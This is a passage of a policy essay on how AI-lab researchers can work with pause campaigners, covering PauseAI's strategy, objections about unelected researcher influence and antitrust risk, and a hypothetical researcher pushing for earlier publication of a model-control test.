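PauseAI comes closest to asking lab staff to be insider activists. Its *Take action* tells people who work in AI to talk to managers and colleagues about the risks and get them to take an institutional position. It also suggests holding a seminar on AI safety at work. But it begins by asking them not to work towards superintelligence or share ideas that would speed AI up, which would rule out much of what many lab employees do.

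In PauseAI's wider strategy, lab researchers matter mainly when they leave. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which a successful movement needs citizens, change agents, reformers and rebels. They describe reformers as people who work inside institutions, but they give this role to policy organisations such as ControlAI, which brief politicians. They cite researchers who quit labs over safety as an example of "elite defection", which signals to everyone else that something is wrong. This may undervalue researchers who stay, because they can keep raising a demand for years after a resignation would have dropped out of the news.

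PauseAI US is much more hostile. In Shapira's interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore names and criticises people in AI safety who she thinks have sold out, including employees of both companies. One argument for this approach is that public disapproval could make lab jobs less attractive and so slow the companies down. But it also makes it harder for sympathetic employees to talk to campaigners. PauseAI regards personal attacks as unethical and has publicly withdrawn its support from the leaders of PauseAI US, so researchers who want to work with campaigners have to know which organisation they are dealing with.

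Trazzi invited lab employees to join Stop the AI Race's march from OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. He asked them to help call on the mayor to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. An employee who marched would take a big risk for a small gain, because they would add little that other marchers don't.

Other campaigners use what lab staff have said without needing their cooperation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on 20 October, quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. In 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, which collects documents and statements by former employees about how OpenAI is run. Quoting public statements breaks no confidentiality rule and requires no private contact,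 so it is probably the safest way for staff to help a campaign. But staff lose control over what their words are used to support. Hubinger, for example, did not call for a freeze in the post that the protesters quote.

Coxon's resignation shows how the two sides can complement each other without coordinating. Fortune (2026) criticised his statement for directing its main appeal at other researchers and giving the public nothing to do. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, soon urged supporters to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He suggested specific requests, such as a pause treaty between the United States and China and a summit in Britain.

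These requests were aimed at governments, as is much of the campaigning in this field. ControlAI (2025) reported that more than 85 British politicians supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. If campaigners mainly want a law or a treaty, they need someone who can explain the technology to legislators more than someone who can reach a lab's managers. Fournes says that politicians and journalists want to speak about AI but know they lack the technical background. Lab researchers could explain it using only published information, though they may prefer to do so independently of campaigners. Fournes notes that even Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who doesn't work for a lab, deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect his position in the middle.

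### Do researchers get a veto that nobody voted for?

One objection is that if researchers do become effective brokers, a small group of highly paid, unelected people could block decisions by companies and governments. A source close to the Trump administration made a related complaint, telling Curi that OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy" because of its researchers. Policymakers also complained that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others, which makes a company hard to negotiate with.

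The best evidence for this objection is an episode in which staff sided with management. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) describes how hundreds of employees stood by Sam Altman when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Many threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board's job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and the employees helped to overturn its decision. Powerful researchers may also use their power against the people responsible for oversight.

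One reply is that company executives are unelected too. When researchers persuade a company to support a bill, elected legislators still have to pass it. A White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner, so even people close to the administration disagree about whether there is a problem.

This answers the objection to persuasion better than the objection to threats. Researchers who threaten to resign to stop a company from signing a contract with an elected government are doing more than advising. Still, they are withholding their own work, and the government can change the law or turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Palantir took over Google's part of Project Maven. The objections apply least to a broker who takes a demand to the proper committee, discloses which group it came from and lets the committee decide.

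### Could cooperation between labs break antitrust law?

Many of the demands that researchers find easiest to support would bind every lab at once, which creates a legal problem. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

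The general worry is reasonable, because competitors who agree to hold back better products can leave customers paying more for worse ones. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

The legal risk to researchers depends on what they do. American courts generally allow competitors to jointly ask the government for a policy, even one that would limit competition, which should protect most of the July letter. A researcher who only tries to persuade their own employer isn't making an agreement between companies. Shared methods for testing models are probably less risky than a shared limit on training them. American law also exempts much collective action by workers, but the exemption is weaker when they act with employers,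 so a conditional pledge would be safer without executives' signatures.

Stop the AI Race's demand may be the most exposed to the antitrust objection, because promises to stop if every competitor stops look a lot like an agreement to limit output. A law or treaty would avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying the government. Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would also help researchers, because a company lawyer who is unsure of the rules can easily tell them to stop talking to their counterparts at other labs.

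### One demand, followed through a lab

In June 2025, PauseAI held what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Earlier that year, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. A hypothetical campaign with a similar complaint shows how far an insider could take a demand. Suppose campaigners ask a Californian lab with procedures like OpenAI's to publish, at least 14 days before releasing a new model, its test of whether the model can evade human control. Ana, an invented safety researcher who helps run that test, agrees with them.

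Ana can meet the campaigners, discuss the lab's published reports on earlier models and give her own opinion of what a useful report would contain. She can't tell them the results, the planned release date or who is likely to object, and she could lose her job just for meeting them. It would be safer for the campaigners to send their demand to the lab publicly, so Ana can respond to a document everyone has seen.

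Ana then looks for an existing commitment. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new model. Publishing on the day of release is therefore legal, and the campaigners are asking for more than the law requires. Ana can report a breach if the lab's own safety policy promises earlier publication. Otherwise, the procedure for raising concerns probably won't help her.

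So Ana needs a proposal, which she can write as part of her job. If the team normally finishes the test five days before release, giving 14 days' notice would delay the release by nine days, and colleagues will point out that a rival could use those days. Ana might suggest starting the test earlier, or publishing the method and the pass mark 14 days ahead and the results as soon as they are ready. She could also leave out of the published version any details that would help someone misuse the model. The campaigners might think this concedes too much, but she can't consult them on a confidential draft.

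Next, the proposal needs a sponsor, such as the head of safety, to start moving it toward the board's safety committee. It is most likely to stall at this step. The head of safety may have more urgent requests to make of the same executives, or may not reply, as happened to Turner at Google. Ana can ask again, find colleagues who will support her, and, if a competitor already publishes early, point to that example.

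If the lab refuses, she has few lawful ways to continue. Whistleblower law probably wouldn't protect a report to the state attorney general, because refusing to publish two weeks early doesn't break SB 53 or, by itself, create a danger of catastrophe. If the lab has approved her to speak to its embedded evaluators, she can suggest that they examine the test and when the team finished it, although their own report may come out after the release. She can also say publicly that all labs should publish before release, without mentioning the internal decision, though she would risk her job. The campaigners can do more at this point, such as asking legislators to put the 14 days into law.

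If the lab agrees, Ana becomes more useful because she can compare the published summary with what the test found. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the summary misled readers by leaving out a serious failure, she could report it to the attorney general with legal protection. She still couldn't tell the campaigners, who might keep praising the summary until an investigation became public.
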